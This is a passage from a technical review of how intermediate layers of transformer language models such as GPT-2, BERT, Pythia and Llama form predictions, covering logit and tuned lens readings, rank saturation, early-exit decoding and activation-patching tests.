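In layers 1 to 9, the keys responded mostly to surface patterns, such as texts that end in the same word. In the upper layers, they responded more to meaning, such as texts about television shows. The researchers also decoded each value vector and compared its top token with the word that followed the key's best-matching text. The two almost never agreed in layers 1 to 10, but the agreement rate then rose to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for a random token. The low agreement in the lower layers doesn't prove that they contribute nothing to the choice of word, because they may use a different encoding.

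A layer's prediction rarely comes from one dominant pattern. A typical input activated hundreds of keys per layer, and in at least 68% of examples the top token of the feed-forward output did not match the top token of any individual value vector.

The 2022 study used this breakdown to compare tokens that gain first place with tokens that lose it. For 2,000 examples, the researchers took the ten largest terms in a layer's sum and recorded how much each one changed the token's logit. These are the averages for the 24-layer GPT-2:

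| Token | Highest of the ten | Mean of the ten | Lowest of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes first place and keeps it | 8.5 | 1.3 | −4.9 |
| Loses first place | 4.0 | 0.1 | −3.6 |

When a token stops being the top prediction, its own logit shows almost no net change. It falls behind mainly because other tokens' logits rise more. An early prediction can therefore be replaced without any layer suppressing it.

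In GPT-2's last two layers, by contrast, some of the largest terms strongly lower the logit of the leading token. Geva and colleagues trace the most extreme terms to 1.7% of GPT-2's value vectors. Some of these vectors are in the upper layers and promote rare tokens, and the researchers suggest that these vectors pass on the existing ranking without changing its top. The analysis covers only the feed-forward blocks, so it doesn't show how often attention changes the leading token.

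### Second and third choices

Once the top token is fixed, later layers continue to reorder the tokens below it. In *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024) extended the definition of saturation to lower ranks. The k-th place saturates at the layer from which the same token holds that place through the final layer. They applied the logit lens to the 48-layer GPT-2 as it processed 60,000 tokens of news text, and compared when the first five places saturated. On average, the places saturated in order, from first to fifth.

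They found the same order in ViT-L/16, a 24-layer image classifier, and for the first three places in Whisper-large, a speech recognition model. They explain the order as a series of separate tasks, in which the model determines the top token, then switches to the second, then to the third. As evidence, they trained a simple classifier to identify from a GPT-2 hidden state which place the model was working on. It was 91.4% accurate, compared with 20% for guessing. They balanced the training data across layers so that the classifier could not succeed just by recognising the depth.

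Part of the order, however, follows from how rankings work. When "cat" overtakes "the" for first place, "the" usually drops to second, so both places change. When "sat" later overtakes "the" for second place, first place doesn't change. A late change in first place therefore nearly always changes second place too, but second place can change on its own. Randomly reordering tokens that are next to each other in the ranking would produce the same sequence.

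Lioubashevski and colleagues guarded against one form of this problem by counting ties as disagreements with the expected order. They also found that the real saturation layers were always closer to the expected order than 1,000 random shuffles of them. But shuffling removes the dependence between neighbouring places, so the comparison cannot show whether that dependence explains the order.

Their more informative experiment used an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. The places still tended to saturate in order up to the fourth, though less strictly than in the trained model, and the classifier was 86.1% accurate, against 33.3% by chance. An untrained model has learned nothing about which words are likely, so the order alone is poor evidence that training produces a step-by-step method for choosing them. The researchers attribute the order to the architecture.

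They included only positions where the top prediction had stopped changing by 85% of the depth, so that enough layers remained to study. In the 24-layer GPT-2, only about 37% of the examples in Geva and colleagues' count would have qualified. For those positions, the result still matters to anyone who treats saturation as the end of the computation, because the model outputs a distribution, and a program that samples from it also depends on the lower-ranked words.

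### Frequent tokens in the first layers

Saturation counts show when the final token becomes the top prediction, but not which tokens it replaces. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* sorted the top token at every layer by how common it is in English Wikipedia. The study used the tuned lenses that Belrose and colleagues published for GPT2-XL (the 48-layer GPT-2), Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. The test texts were Wikipedia paragraphs cut off at a random word boundary, leaving anywhere from two words, such as "Several different", to several sentences.

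In all four models, the most frequent tokens dominate the early readings and then give way to rarer ones. The study puts numbers on two of them:

| Model | Top tokens at layer 1 that are among the ten most frequent | Final predictions among the ten most frequent |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | over 75% | about 33% |
| Llama3-8B | about 57% | about 30% |

These ten tokens make up only 23–25% of the Wikipedia text. Tokens outside the thousand most frequent show the opposite trend, rising from about 10% of the early readings to roughly four times that share by the last layer.

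The study then measured the flip rate, the share of top tokens at a layer that differ from the final prediction. Almost 80% of the frequent tokens that Pythia's first layer ranks highest are later replaced. For tokens outside the hundred most frequent, the rate is close to 100%. Llama3-8B shows a similar pattern, and flip rates fall with depth in both models. The study reports a flip rate of approximately 60–80% across early layers.

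The study calls this process "Guess-then-Refine". Early in the network, a position has gathered little context, so the best available guesses are words that are common in any text. Later layers replace most of these guesses with words that fit the specific text.

The first layer's choice among the frequent tokens probably depends on the input to some extent. If about 20% of Pythia's frequent guesses remain the final prediction, guesses that ignored the text could match that rate only if the guessed words made up about 20% of the final predictions. All ten frequent tokens together account for 33%, and "the" makes up just 4–5% of the corpus, so a single word is unlikely to reach 20%. The choice may depend only on the current token, however, since "in" is often followed by "the" whatever the rest of the sentence contains.

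### Whether the lens supplies the guesses

The tuned lens learns by minimising a divergence in which common tokens carry the most weight, so it may favour these tokens because it has learned to decode them better than rare ones. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* reports several checks for this bias.

As a first check, the study averaged the probability that the tuned lens gave each token in the vocabulary over many texts and compared this with the token's average probability in the final output. On Pythia, the two averages matched closely at the four intermediate layers shown, so the tuned lens doesn't inflate frequent tokens on average. The logit lens gave frequent tokens far too little probability in early layers.

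But a lens that used no information from the hidden state could also pass this check. Suppose the model finally predicts "the" with near certainty in 40% of texts and a different rare word in each of the others. If a lens cannot distinguish the texts, its best prediction is to give "the" a probability of 40% every time. Its average probabilities would match those of the final output, but its top token would be "the" in every text, and in 60% of texts the top token would change by the final layer. Frequent tokens can therefore be the top early prediction in most texts even when the average probabilities are unbiased.

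The study also argues that a fault in the training method would affect every layer, because each layer's lens was trained in the same way. Frequent tokens dominate the predictions only in the early layers. This is good evidence against a constant preference for common words, but a lens that predicts common words when a state contains little information it can use would also do so mainly in early layers.

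In a third check, the researchers retrained the lens for Pythia and reduced the influence of "the" on the training loss by a factor of 1,000, so that it counted about as much as a word outside the hundred most frequent. In the early layers, "the" was still the second most frequent top token. This is the strongest of the checks, because predicting "the" now reduced the loss very little, but it is not fully conclusive. The lens changes only the hidden state, not the output vectors, so it cannot adjust one token's score independently of the others. If "the" has an output vector similar to those of other common words, training on those words would raise its score too.

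The logit lens, by contrast, has no trained correction, and most of its top tokens in the same early layers come from outside the thousand most frequent. The study attributes this to the logit lens decoding early layers poorly. This rare group contains tens of thousands of tokens, so a lens that returned tokens more or less at random would almost always pick one of them.

That explanation is plausible, and it fits the nonsense words that appear in many early logit lens readings. It also means that only the tuned lens supports the claim about frequent guesses. Some of these guesses may come from the lens's constant vector rather than from the state, as most of the early difference between the two lenses did on Claude. A safer interpretation is that early states contain too little information for a trained decoder to do much better than guessing common words. This does not establish whether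 the model itself makes a guess at that depth.

### Two ranges for early disagreement

The flip rate is the percentage of early top tokens that differ from the model's final prediction. It equals 100% minus Precision@1, so we can compare it directly with the fitted linear map's results. Yom Din and colleagues' scores imply a flip rate of 55–72% for GPT-2.

| | Fitted linear map | *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* |
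|---|---|---|
| Models | 48-layer GPT-2 | the same GPT-2, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B |
| What the map learns to match | final hidden state | final probabilities |
| Test text | single Wikipedia sentences | Wikipedia paragraphs cut at a random point |
| Early top tokens that differ from the final prediction | 55–72% | approximately 60–80% |

The ranges overlap between 60% and 72%, although they come from different maps and partly different models. Neither study defines early layers in a way that lets us compare the figures layer by layer. The slightly higher range may reflect the newer models, the longer texts or a different choice of layers.

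The two studies report similar numbers, but Yom Din and colleagues emphasise that early states often approximate the final prediction, while the later study emphasises that many early predictions change in later layers.

In the later study, rare words predicted at the first layer almost never remain the final prediction, so nearly all agreement at that layer comes from common words. This is another reason to doubt that early agreement in a next-token model reflects the context, though it does not apply in the same way to BERT.

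### Function words, content words and facts

Averages over all tokens hide large differences between kinds of word. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* ran 100,000 prefixes through each model and grouped the predicted words by part of speech. For each prefix, it looked for the earliest layer at which the tuned lens ranked the model's final prediction first.

In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which both have 32 layers, determiners such as "the" first became the top-ranked prediction around layer 5 on average. Punctuation and prepositions also reached the top rank early, while nouns, verbs and adjectives took until around layer 20. In GPT2-XL, function words also reached the top rank earlier than content words.

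This measure records the first match rather than saturation, and the study notes that tokens often lose first place again. Counting the first match most favors tokens that the lens guesses by default. If the lens returned "the" at layer 1 for every text, every final prediction of "the" would count as having arrived at layer 1, and no noun could. The study therefore also plots the last time a token crosses each rank, which is closer to saturation. It also notes that word frequency could explain the difference between parts of speech, and uses factual questions to separate frequency from difficulty.

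The prompts came from MQuAKE, a dataset of facts with short answers. A typical prompt is "The Statue of Liberty is located in", and the answer is "New York City". The researchers kept only prompts that the model answered correctly and tracked each token of the answer.

In Pythia, one-token answers first became the top prediction around layer 15. For three-token answers, the first token appeared around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. In Llama3-8B, one-token answers appeared around layer 20 and the first token of longer answers around layer 25. In GPT2-XL, the first token also appeared at a later layer than the tokens after it.

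The study interprets this as evidence that harder steps use more depth. Choosing the first token means choosing the answer, whereas "City" is an easy guess after "New York". The model may not need to recall the fact to predict "City", because "New York" is already in the input and the two often appear together. The study also mentions that the model may already prepare later tokens while it predicts the first, which could contribute to the pattern.

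The results for the three positions also come from different sets of prompts. For GPT2-XL, the three-token answers contributed 98 prompts at the first position, 480 at the second and 631 at the third. For Pythia, the counts were 409, 846 and 924. Facts where a model gets the first token right may be unusual in other ways, so the differences in depth between positions may partly reflect differences between the facts.

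Only part of this finding held for wrong answers. The researchers used Google's Gemini 2.5 to identify cases where a model had given a false fact, such as "New York" for the capital of the USA, and to mark where the answer ended. As with correct answers, later tokens appeared at earlier layers than the first. However, the first token of a longer answer needed more layers than a one-token answer only when the answer was correct.

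### A default answer that lasts until the end

When a task allows only a few answers, early readings can look settled without containing the answer. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* gave each model four solved examples followed by a new question, and recorded the average rank of every permitted answer at each layer. The tasks included answering multiple-choice exam questions with options A to D and labelling film reviews as positive or negative.

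The permitted answers usually rose to the top ranks in the first half of the network, but the choice between them came much later. On the exam questions, the leading option in Pythia kept changing, though it was somewhat more often A in the middle layers and C or D near the end. On the reviews, "positive" stayed ahead on average until the last layer. This kind of bias toward particular answers was most extreme in GPT2-XL, the smallest of the four models.

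Early agreement with the output can be misleading. If half of the reviews end with the label "positive", a layer that always ranks "positive" first agrees with the output half of the time. For those reviews, the prediction would even count as saturated from that layer on. Only the reviews that end as "negative" show that the layer ranks "positive" first by default.

### When correct information does not reach the output

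In the cases so far, later layers mostly improved on early predictions, but they can also move a prediction away from the right answer. In the passage where the correct word after "175" was "billion", GPT-2's prediction changed from "million" to a comma. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, looked for a systematic example in counting the letters in a word, a task that is surprisingly hard for language models.

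Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters were tested on 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The correct answers 1, 2 and 3 were equally common, so guessing would give 33% accuracy. Most models scored close to that. Qwen and Gemma nearly always answered "1", and the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

The hidden states nonetheless contained much of the necessary information. The researchers trained linear probes to read how many times a letter occurs in a word. At the word's last token, the probes were more than 80% accurate at most layers, even though none of the test words had appeared in training. They could also decode the correct count when the model went on to give a wrong answer. In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, probe accuracy fell below 80% at the end of the prompt, where the model has to produce its answer.

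To see what happens to this information, Datta and colleagues applied the logit lens to about 100 prompts with wrong answers. At each layer, they measured the gap

$$\Delta_p=P(\text{answer given})-P(\text{correct answer}).$$

The gap widened most in the final layers. In Qwen, the last feed-forward block added about 8 percentage points to the gap on average, the attention block before it added 9, and the feed-forward block of the second-to-last layer added 4. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the last feed-forward block added about 7.5 points. The researchers conclude that late components suppress the correct answer in favour of a simple default.

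The gap is a weak measure of suppression, however, because it can widen while the correct answer gains probability. Suppose an intermediate layer gives 10% to the wrong answer "1", 5% to the correct answer "2" and the rest to unrelated tokens. If the final output gives 60% to "1" and 25% to "2", the gap grows from 5 to 35 percentage points even though the probability of the correct answer increases fivefold.

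The selection of prompts also guarantees part of the result. The model answered every prompt wrongly, so by the end its answer must be more probable than the correct one. In early layers, the lens gives both numbers little probability, so the gap in probability must be small. The gap therefore has to widen somewhere, and the useful finding is how few components widen it.

The results also don't show that the correct count was ever the top token at an earlier layer. The early evidence comes from probes trained separately for each letter. The letter to count is fixed for each probe, whereas the model has to combine the word's spelling with the letter named in the prompt. The probes therefore show that the model encodes spelling in detail, but they give less support to the paper's stronger claim that models often compute the correct answer internally and then fail to express it.

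The gap also widened late in the larger versions, which have 7 to 9 billion parameters, and in the versions trained to follow instructions. Most of the instruction-trained versions switched to alternating between "1" and "2", which brought their accuracy to around 40%.

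## Stopping the computation early

Early exit tests whether early agreement is useful in practice. If many predictions have settled by the middle of the network, a program should be able to stop there for those tokens and lose little accuracy. Researchers who count early agreement can compare each intermediate reading with the final prediction, but a program that stops early never computes that prediction, so it has to estimate from the intermediate reading alone whether that reading is right.

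In the experiments it calls early exiting, *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* runs the whole model without deciding when to stop, and counts how often the tuned lens's top token at each layer matches the final prediction.

### A rule for when to stop

Yom Din and colleagues took their rule from Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, a Google study on speeding up text generation. After each layer, the program decodes the hidden state and subtracts the second-highest probability, $p_2$, from the highest, $p_1$. It stops at position $i$ if

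$$p_1-p_2 \;>\; 0.9\,\lambda+0.1\,e^{-4i/N}.$$

The parameter $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1, and higher values make the program more cautious. For Yom Din and colleagues, $N$ is the average length of the input up to the tested position. For Schuster and colleagues, it is the maximum length of the output, and $i$ counts the tokens generated so far. With $\lambda=0.5$ and $i=N$, the threshold is

$$0.9\times 0.5+0.1\,e^{-4}\approx 0.45+0.002=0.452 .$$

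At the start of the text, where $i=0$, it is 0.55.

In the three-token toy model, the early state (2, 1) gives "the" a probability of 0.721 and "cat" 0.265, a gap of 0.456. The program would stop at $i=N$ and output "the", although the full model predicts "cat". It would continue at $i=0$ and output "cat".

The threshold falls along the text because a wrong token near the beginning can affect everything generated after it. When Schuster and colleagues used a constant threshold for news summaries, skipping more layers could lower the similarity to the full model's text by more than 10 points. The falling threshold gave them several intermediate trade-offs between layers saved and similarity. Errors cannot spread this way in Yom Din and colleagues' experiment, which tests one position per sentence and generates no further text.

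### Layers saved in GPT-2 and BERT

Yom Din and colleagues applied the rule to the 24-layer versions of both models. They varied $\lambda$ and recorded the average number of layers run and the Precision@1. These are the results at 95% agreement with the full model:

| Model | Reading | Layers saved | Layers still run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | fitted linear map | 3.3 (13.8%) | 20.7 |
| GPT-2 | logit lens | 1.4 (5.9%) | 22.6 |
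| BERT | fitted linear map | 4.8 (20%) | 19.2 |
| BERT | logit lens | 3.5 (14.6%) | 20.5 |

The fitted map more than doubles the saving in GPT-2, but most of the network still runs. The rule also does better than stopping at the same layer for every input, so the gap between the top two probabilities helps identify readings that match the final prediction.

Counting layers leaves out the arithmetic needed to decode their states. In the 24-layer GPT-2, decoding one state means comparing its 1,024 numbers with 50,257 output vectors, which takes about 51 million multiplications. A layer's weight matrices have about 12.6 million entries, so decoding after every layer takes roughly four times as much arithmetic as applying those matrices to one token. Schuster and colleagues point out that the next layer can start while the program is still decoding. In one of their settings for news summaries,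 the stopping rule cut the average from 8 decoder layers to 5.73 but more than doubled the decoder's arithmetic. They still estimated a speed-up of 1.41 times.

### Knowing which readings to trust

These savings look small next to the 28–45% of positions where the fitted map's early predictions matched the final output of the 48-layer GPT-2. But a program can only stop early at those positions if it can identify them without running the remaining layers.

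Suppose that 40 of 100 readings at some layer match the final prediction. A perfect rule would stop at those 40 positions and make no errors, but a real rule can use only the probabilities. If the 40 most confident readings include 30 that match and 10 that don't, stopping there causes 10 errors, twice as many as a 95% target allows. The program has to raise $\lambda$, which also makes it run more layers at many positions where the early reading was already right.

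The rule can also miss a settled prediction when several words fit equally well. If the full model gives "red" 20% and "blue" 15%, the gap is only 5 points. With $\lambda=0.5$, a layer whose reading matched that distribution would never trigger an exit, so the position could use the whole network even if "red" had ranked first since layer 3.

Many GPT-2 predictions also settle late. We can roughly estimate the most layers that early stopping could save from the saturation counts that Geva and colleagues made with the logit lens. Adding up the share of predictions already saturated at each layer from 1 to 23 gives the average number of layers saved by stopping exactly at saturation. For the 24-layer GPT-2, their figures give between about 3.5 and 5.2 layers. A program that recognised saturation at once would therefore still run around 19 or 20 layers on average. A program could save more by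 using a better lens, or by stopping at a correct reading that a later layer briefly overturns. Even so, the estimate suggests that imperfect confidence explains only part of why the saving is small.

### Training a model to exit early

Yom Din and colleagues read an unmodified model, but most early-exit systems train either new classifiers on top of the intermediate layers or the layers themselves. Results from those systems can show what a network is able to do at a given depth after such training, which may be much more than the original model does there.

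In *DeeBERT*, Xin, Tang and colleagues (2020) came close to reading an unmodified network. They fine-tuned BERT on a classification task as usual, froze it, and then trained a small classifier after each layer. The program stops when the entropy of the predicted labels, a measure of uncertainty, falls below a threshold. On film reviews, the 12-layer BERT took 21% less time with a loss of 0.2 percentage points of accuracy, or 40% less time with a loss of 0.6 points. On RTE, a small dataset for logical inference, it took only 11% less time with a loss of 0.6 points. These tasks have two or three possible labels, so the results provide little evidence about when BERT can choose among 30,000 tokens.

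In *BERT Loses Patience*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2020) trained the classifiers together with the network and stopped the computation once the predicted label had stayed the same for a set number of layers, rather than once a classifier was confident enough. This resembles waiting for saturation. In their main experiments the label had to stay the same for six further layers, so a 12-layer model could stop at layer 7 at the earliest, for a maximum speed-up of about 1.7 times. BERT ran 1.62 times faster, so most inputs must have kept one label from almost the first layer. Accuracy fell from 84.5% to 83.6% on a large inference dataset and from 92.1% to 92.0% on film reviews.

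Early exit made ALBERT slightly more accurate as well as faster. On a paraphrase dataset, ALBERT's confidence kept growing with depth, but its error rate rose after layer 10, so later layers were replacing some correct answers with wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues suspect that BERT did not benefit in the same way because its middle layers had never been connected to an output layer during pretraining.

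Schuster and colleagues trained an 8-layer version of Google's T5, which reads text with one stack of layers (the encoder) and writes the output with another (the decoder). They trained every decoder layer to predict the next token, giving later layers more weight. They also ran an oracle, a test program that is given the final layer's prediction and stops at the first layer whose top token matches it. On news summaries, the oracle used an average of 1.53 layers per token. Its summaries scored 38.24 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference summary, against 38.32 for the full model.

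Without that knowledge, the confidence rule needed 5.73 layers to keep the average difference from the full model's text within 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a tolerance of 0.25, it needed 2.62 layers. Part of the gap between these figures and the oracle's 1.53 comes from a statistical safety margin, but much of it comes from not knowing which early predictions to trust. The oracle's figure doesn't apply to GPT-2, which wasn't trained to make predictions from its early layers.

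### Why later tokens need the skipped layers

GPT-2's late layers can matter even after a token's prediction has settled, because later positions attend to that token's states at every layer. At layer 13, for example, the attention block computes two sets of vectors, keys and values, from the layer 12 states of all positions up to the current one. The keys determine how much weight each position receives, and the block averages the values using those weights. Programs store both in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them for each new token. If an earlier token stopped at layer 8, it has no layer 12 state, so its cache entry for layer 13 is missing.

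This problem didn't affect the savings in the table above, because Yom Din and colleagues tested one position in each sentence after running the full model on all the others. It also doesn't arise when BERT fills a single gap or classifies a text, because the whole input can stop at the same layer and no more tokens follow.

For text generation, Schuster and colleagues copied the last computed state into all the skipped layers, and each layer computed its own keys and values from the copy. The oracle's score of 38.24 includes this approximation, so the approximation did very little harm. When they copied the keys and values themselves instead, the score dropped to 23.02. An early state apparently contained enough information for later tokens, but each layer had to compute its own keys and values from it. T5's decoder also attends to the output of the encoder, which always runs in full on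 the article. GPT-2 has no encoder, so missing states could do more damage there.

*River-LLM* (Shen and Zou, 2026) compared several ways to handle the states missing from skipped layers, using Meta's decoder-only Llama 3.2 1B. One method hides a token from later tokens at every layer it skipped. It had to run more layers than the others to reach the same accuracy, which indicates that later tokens use the missing states. Recomputing the states when a later token needs them preserves accuracy but loses much of the time saved. Another method lets each token exit no later than the one before it, so no states are missing, but a hard token late in the text can't use all the layers.

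Yom Din and colleagues found that replacing late attention in GPT-2 did less damage than replacing any other component. This is indirect evidence, and it suggests that later tokens often depend little on these late states. But they measured only the next token at one position, and small errors can add up over a long text.

### Early exit in models from 2023 to 2026

Reading an unmodified model saves even less in most newer models. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, decoded the intermediate states with the logit lens. Their program stopped when the logits were similar enough to the final ones, which it could check because the researchers had supplied the final logits. They chose the threshold that skipped the most layers while accuracy fell by no more than 5%. These are the shares of layers skipped on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice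 exam questions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 4.69% | 2.13% |
| Llama3-8B | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| Llama4-Scout | 0.32% | 0.18% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.10% | 0.62% |
| OpenAI's OSS-20B | 7.26% | 4.48% |

Llama3-8B has 32 layers, so skipping 0.18% of them means skipping one layer about every 17 tokens. Wei and colleagues suggest that newer training methods leave fewer redundant layers, although OSS-20B does not fit the trend. They also found that the middle layers of Pythia 12B became less similar to the last layer during training.

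They describe these figures as an upper bound, but their criterion is stricter than necessary because it compares the logits of the whole vocabulary and can reject a layer whose top token is already right. The oracle that Schuster and colleagues used would have stopped at that layer. A fitted map might also have recovered more, as it did in GPT-2. The study used only 100 prompts per dataset and did not test GPT-2.

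*TIDE* (2026) adds a router that determines when each token exits, without changing the model's weights. The software supports GPT-2, but the published tests used two newer models with 8 billion parameters. During generation, 99% of tokens exited early, yet throughput rose by at most 8.1%. The share of tokens that exit early is therefore a poor measure of how much work a system saves.

The fastest of these 2026 systems is River-LLM, which ran 1.53 to 2.16 times as fast as the full model on mathematics and programming tasks without any training. A token that exits early still passes through copies of all the remaining layers, whose weights Shen and Zou compressed to 4 bits each. The copies run about 2.4 times as fast as the originals and fill in the missing keys and values. The speedup is weak evidence that predictions settle early, since the token still goes through an approximation of every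 remaining layer.

The earlier systems in Shen and Zou's comparison, including some from 2025, all train an exit layer, a draft model or a component that decides what to skip. *FlexEE* (2026) trains the network itself by connecting one shared output layer to several intermediate layers. Before this training, the shallow and middle layers gave unreliable predictions. The paper gives this as the reason early exit often degrades the text that off-the-shelf models generate.

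## Do interventions confirm what the lens shows?

For early exit, a lens reading only has to match the final output, because the later layers never run. Explaining how a model reaches its output also requires knowing how those layers use the hidden state, which researchers have to test with interventions. The results of these interventions support lens readings better in late layers than in early ones, but few of them concern GPT-2 or BERT.

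### Information that later layers ignore

A decoded token shows that a state contains something the output layer can turn into that token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, therefore describes the readings of both the logit lens and the tuned lens as correlational. It also notes that a state can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Conversely, information that later layers rely on may never appear as a top-ranked token, according to *PatchLens* (2026).

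Adding a third coordinate to the toy model shows both problems. Every output vector is 0 in this coordinate, so it never affects a reading. A later layer adds (−1.5, 2, 0) if the coordinate is 1, and nothing if it is 0. The state (2, 1, 1) then becomes (0.5, 3, 1), and the model outputs "cat". The state (2, 1, 0) doesn't change, and the model outputs "the". The logit lens returns "the" with identical logits for both early states, although the only coordinate where they differ determines the output.

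Suppose instead that a later layer always resets the first coordinate to 0. The lens returns "the" for (2, 1, 0) and gives it a higher probability for (5, 1, 0). The model outputs "cat" both times, so the token the lens reads has no effect on the output.

Ablation and activation patching can detect such cases. Ablation removes a component or a piece of information. To remove what a state encodes along a direction $w$, researchers subtract the part of the state that lies in that direction:

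$$\tilde h = h-\frac{h\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w .$$

With $w=(0,0,1)$, this turns (2, 1, 1) into (2, 1, 0) and changes the output from "cat" to "the". Many studies replace the removed value with an average or a value from another text, because setting it to zero may create a state that never occurs in normal use.

In activation patching, researchers run the model on two texts and copy all or part of a state from the first run into the second. If the second run's output moves towards the first's, the copied values contained information that affects the output.

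An unchanged output after ablation is harder to interpret than a changed one. Barez and colleagues warn that it does not prove the model did not use the information, because the state may contain it twice or the model may reach the same result in another way.

### Two tests of the tuned lens on Pythia

Belrose and colleagues first tested whether the directions that matter to the tuned lens also matter to the model. They proceeded in three steps:

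1. They searched for the direction whose removal from the hidden states at one layer changes the lens's output most. To remove a direction, they set each state's value along it to the average over their texts.
2. They repeated the search, each time looking for a direction at right angles to all the previous ones.
3. They removed each direction from the model's own states at that layer, at all positions at once, and ran the remaining layers.

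They measured both effects in the same way. With $f$ for either the lens or the rest of the model, and $r(h,v)$ for the state after removing direction $v$, the influence of $v$ is

$$\sigma(v;f)=\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(h)\,\|\,f(r(h,v))\big)\big].$$

At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, which has 24 layers, ranking directions by their influence on the lens gave a very similar order to ranking them by their influence on the model, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.89. No direction influenced the lens strongly but the model weakly. The model was somewhat more sensitive than the lens, and even the least influential directions changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits.

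This rules out the worst case, in which the lens relies on features that make no difference to the output. It is weaker evidence that later layers use those features. The residual connection carries the state from layer 18 to the output layer, so removing a direction changes the final logits even if no layer in between uses it. Some directions also vary much more than others from text to text. Removing a direction that varies more changes the state more, which should increase its influence on both the lens and the model. Comparing these directions with random ones that vary equally would show how much of the correlation this explains.

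For the second test, Belrose and colleagues checked whether the lens and the model change in the same way. They took the ten most influential directions at each layer of Pythia 160M and replaced a state's values along them with values from a randomly chosen text, one position at a time. They then compared the resulting changes in the two output distributions. Their measure amounts to a weighted correlation:

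$$\frac{\sum_v w_v s_v r_v}{\sqrt{\sum_v w_v s_v^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_v w_v r_v^2}} .$$

Here $s_v$ is the change in the log probability of token $v$ under the lens and $r_v$ is the change in the model's output, each minus its weighted average. The weight $w_v$ is the model's original probability for the token, which keeps thousands of rare tokens from dominating the result.

The measure does not reflect the size of the changes. If three equally likely tokens change by 1, 0 and −1 under the lens and by 0.1, 0 and −0.1 in the model, the alignment is a perfect 1, although the model's output moved only a tenth as far.

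Alignment was higher at later layers, and at every layer it was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens. The rise with depth is unsurprising, because fewer layers remain that could alter the intervention's effect. But claims about early predictions concern the earlier layers, where alignment is weakest.

### Swapping states between tasks

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* also combines the film reviews with the exam questions in a patching experiment on all four of its models, including the 48-layer GPT-2. The researchers copied the hidden state from the position that produces a review's label and inserted it at the same layer while the model answered an exam question.

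After a patch in an early layer, the model still answered A, B, C or D. After a patch in a later layer, it answered "positive" or "negative", even though the question was from an exam.

Some of this pattern would appear in almost any transformer, because the copied state contains hardly anything about the review before the first layer and alone determines the output after the last. The depth at which the answers switch is the informative part.

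The researchers compared the depth of the switch with a prediction from the tuned lens: the first layer at which the permitted answers fill the top four ranks for the exam questions, or the top two for the reviews. On average, this layer matched the switch in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama2-7B. In Llama3-8B, the lens placed the switch too late because it ranked tokens such as "neutral" and lower-case option letters among the top choices.

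The experiment provides independent evidence, on GPT-2, that a lens reading can predict when a state starts to determine the kind of answer. It doesn't show when a state starts to determine which option the model outputs, because the researchers counted all four letters as the same outcome. Copying states between two exam questions with different answers would test that better. The patch also replaces the whole state, so the part that the lens decodes may not be the part that caused the switch.

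Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, used the logit lens, patching and ablation on the 12-layer GPT-2 and two newer models. They paired sentences that use a word such as "bank" in different senses and swapped states between them. They then measured how many of the ten most probable next tokens matched those of the sentence that supplied the state. These are the GPT-2 results for words with unrelated senses:

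| Layers, counted from 0 | Top-ten tokens that match the source sentence | KL divergence between the lens readings of two senses |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 34% | 2.08 |
| 4–8 | 77–79% | 10.70 |
| 9–11 | 96–97% | 16.45 |

The 34% may reflect almost no effect, because the researchers accepted pairs whose top-ten lists already overlapped by up to 40%. Both columns rise with depth, as they would in any model that builds up context gradually. The lens and patching results also come from different sets of sentences, so the table cannot show whether the lens predicts which pairs will respond to a swap.

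The paper also gives a puzzling example, pairing "I went to the bank for money" with "I went to the bank for fishing". GPT-2's state at "bank" cannot depend on later words, so it is the same in both sentences, and swapping it would change nothing. The reported effects must come from pairs that differ before the ambiguous word, or from swaps at a later position.

The ablation results show the opposite trend. Scott and colleagues set GPT-2's hidden states to zero at a single layer. When that layer was in the first half of the network, the distance between the two senses almost vanished in the layers that followed. When it was a late layer, the distance fell by only 10–11%. These results are compatible because swapping a late state transfers everything the model has computed up to that point, while erasing an early state destroys the input for everything after it. Neither trend alone shows where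 GPT-2 determines which sense applies.

In longer texts, a state can control the next token without determining the final answer. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports swapping states at layer 20 of Qwen3.5-4B just before a candidate answer appeared in the model's written reasoning. The swap often changed which candidate appeared next, but the final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without a swap. The experiment was exploratory. The planned causal test had failed a preliminary check, and the researchers caution that the small difference does not prove that the final answer is insensitive to the state.

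### When later layers compensate

Patching and ablation can also give different results from the lens because the rest of the network reacts to the change. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured this in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a named athlete plays.

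For each attention and feed-forward block, they computed two measures of importance. The first, the direct effect, is how much the block's update itself adds to the logit of the top token. They calculated it by applying the output layer to the update, as the logit lens does, while keeping the normalisation scale of the full run. The second, the total effect, is the change in that logit when they replaced the update with one from a different prompt and recomputed all later layers.

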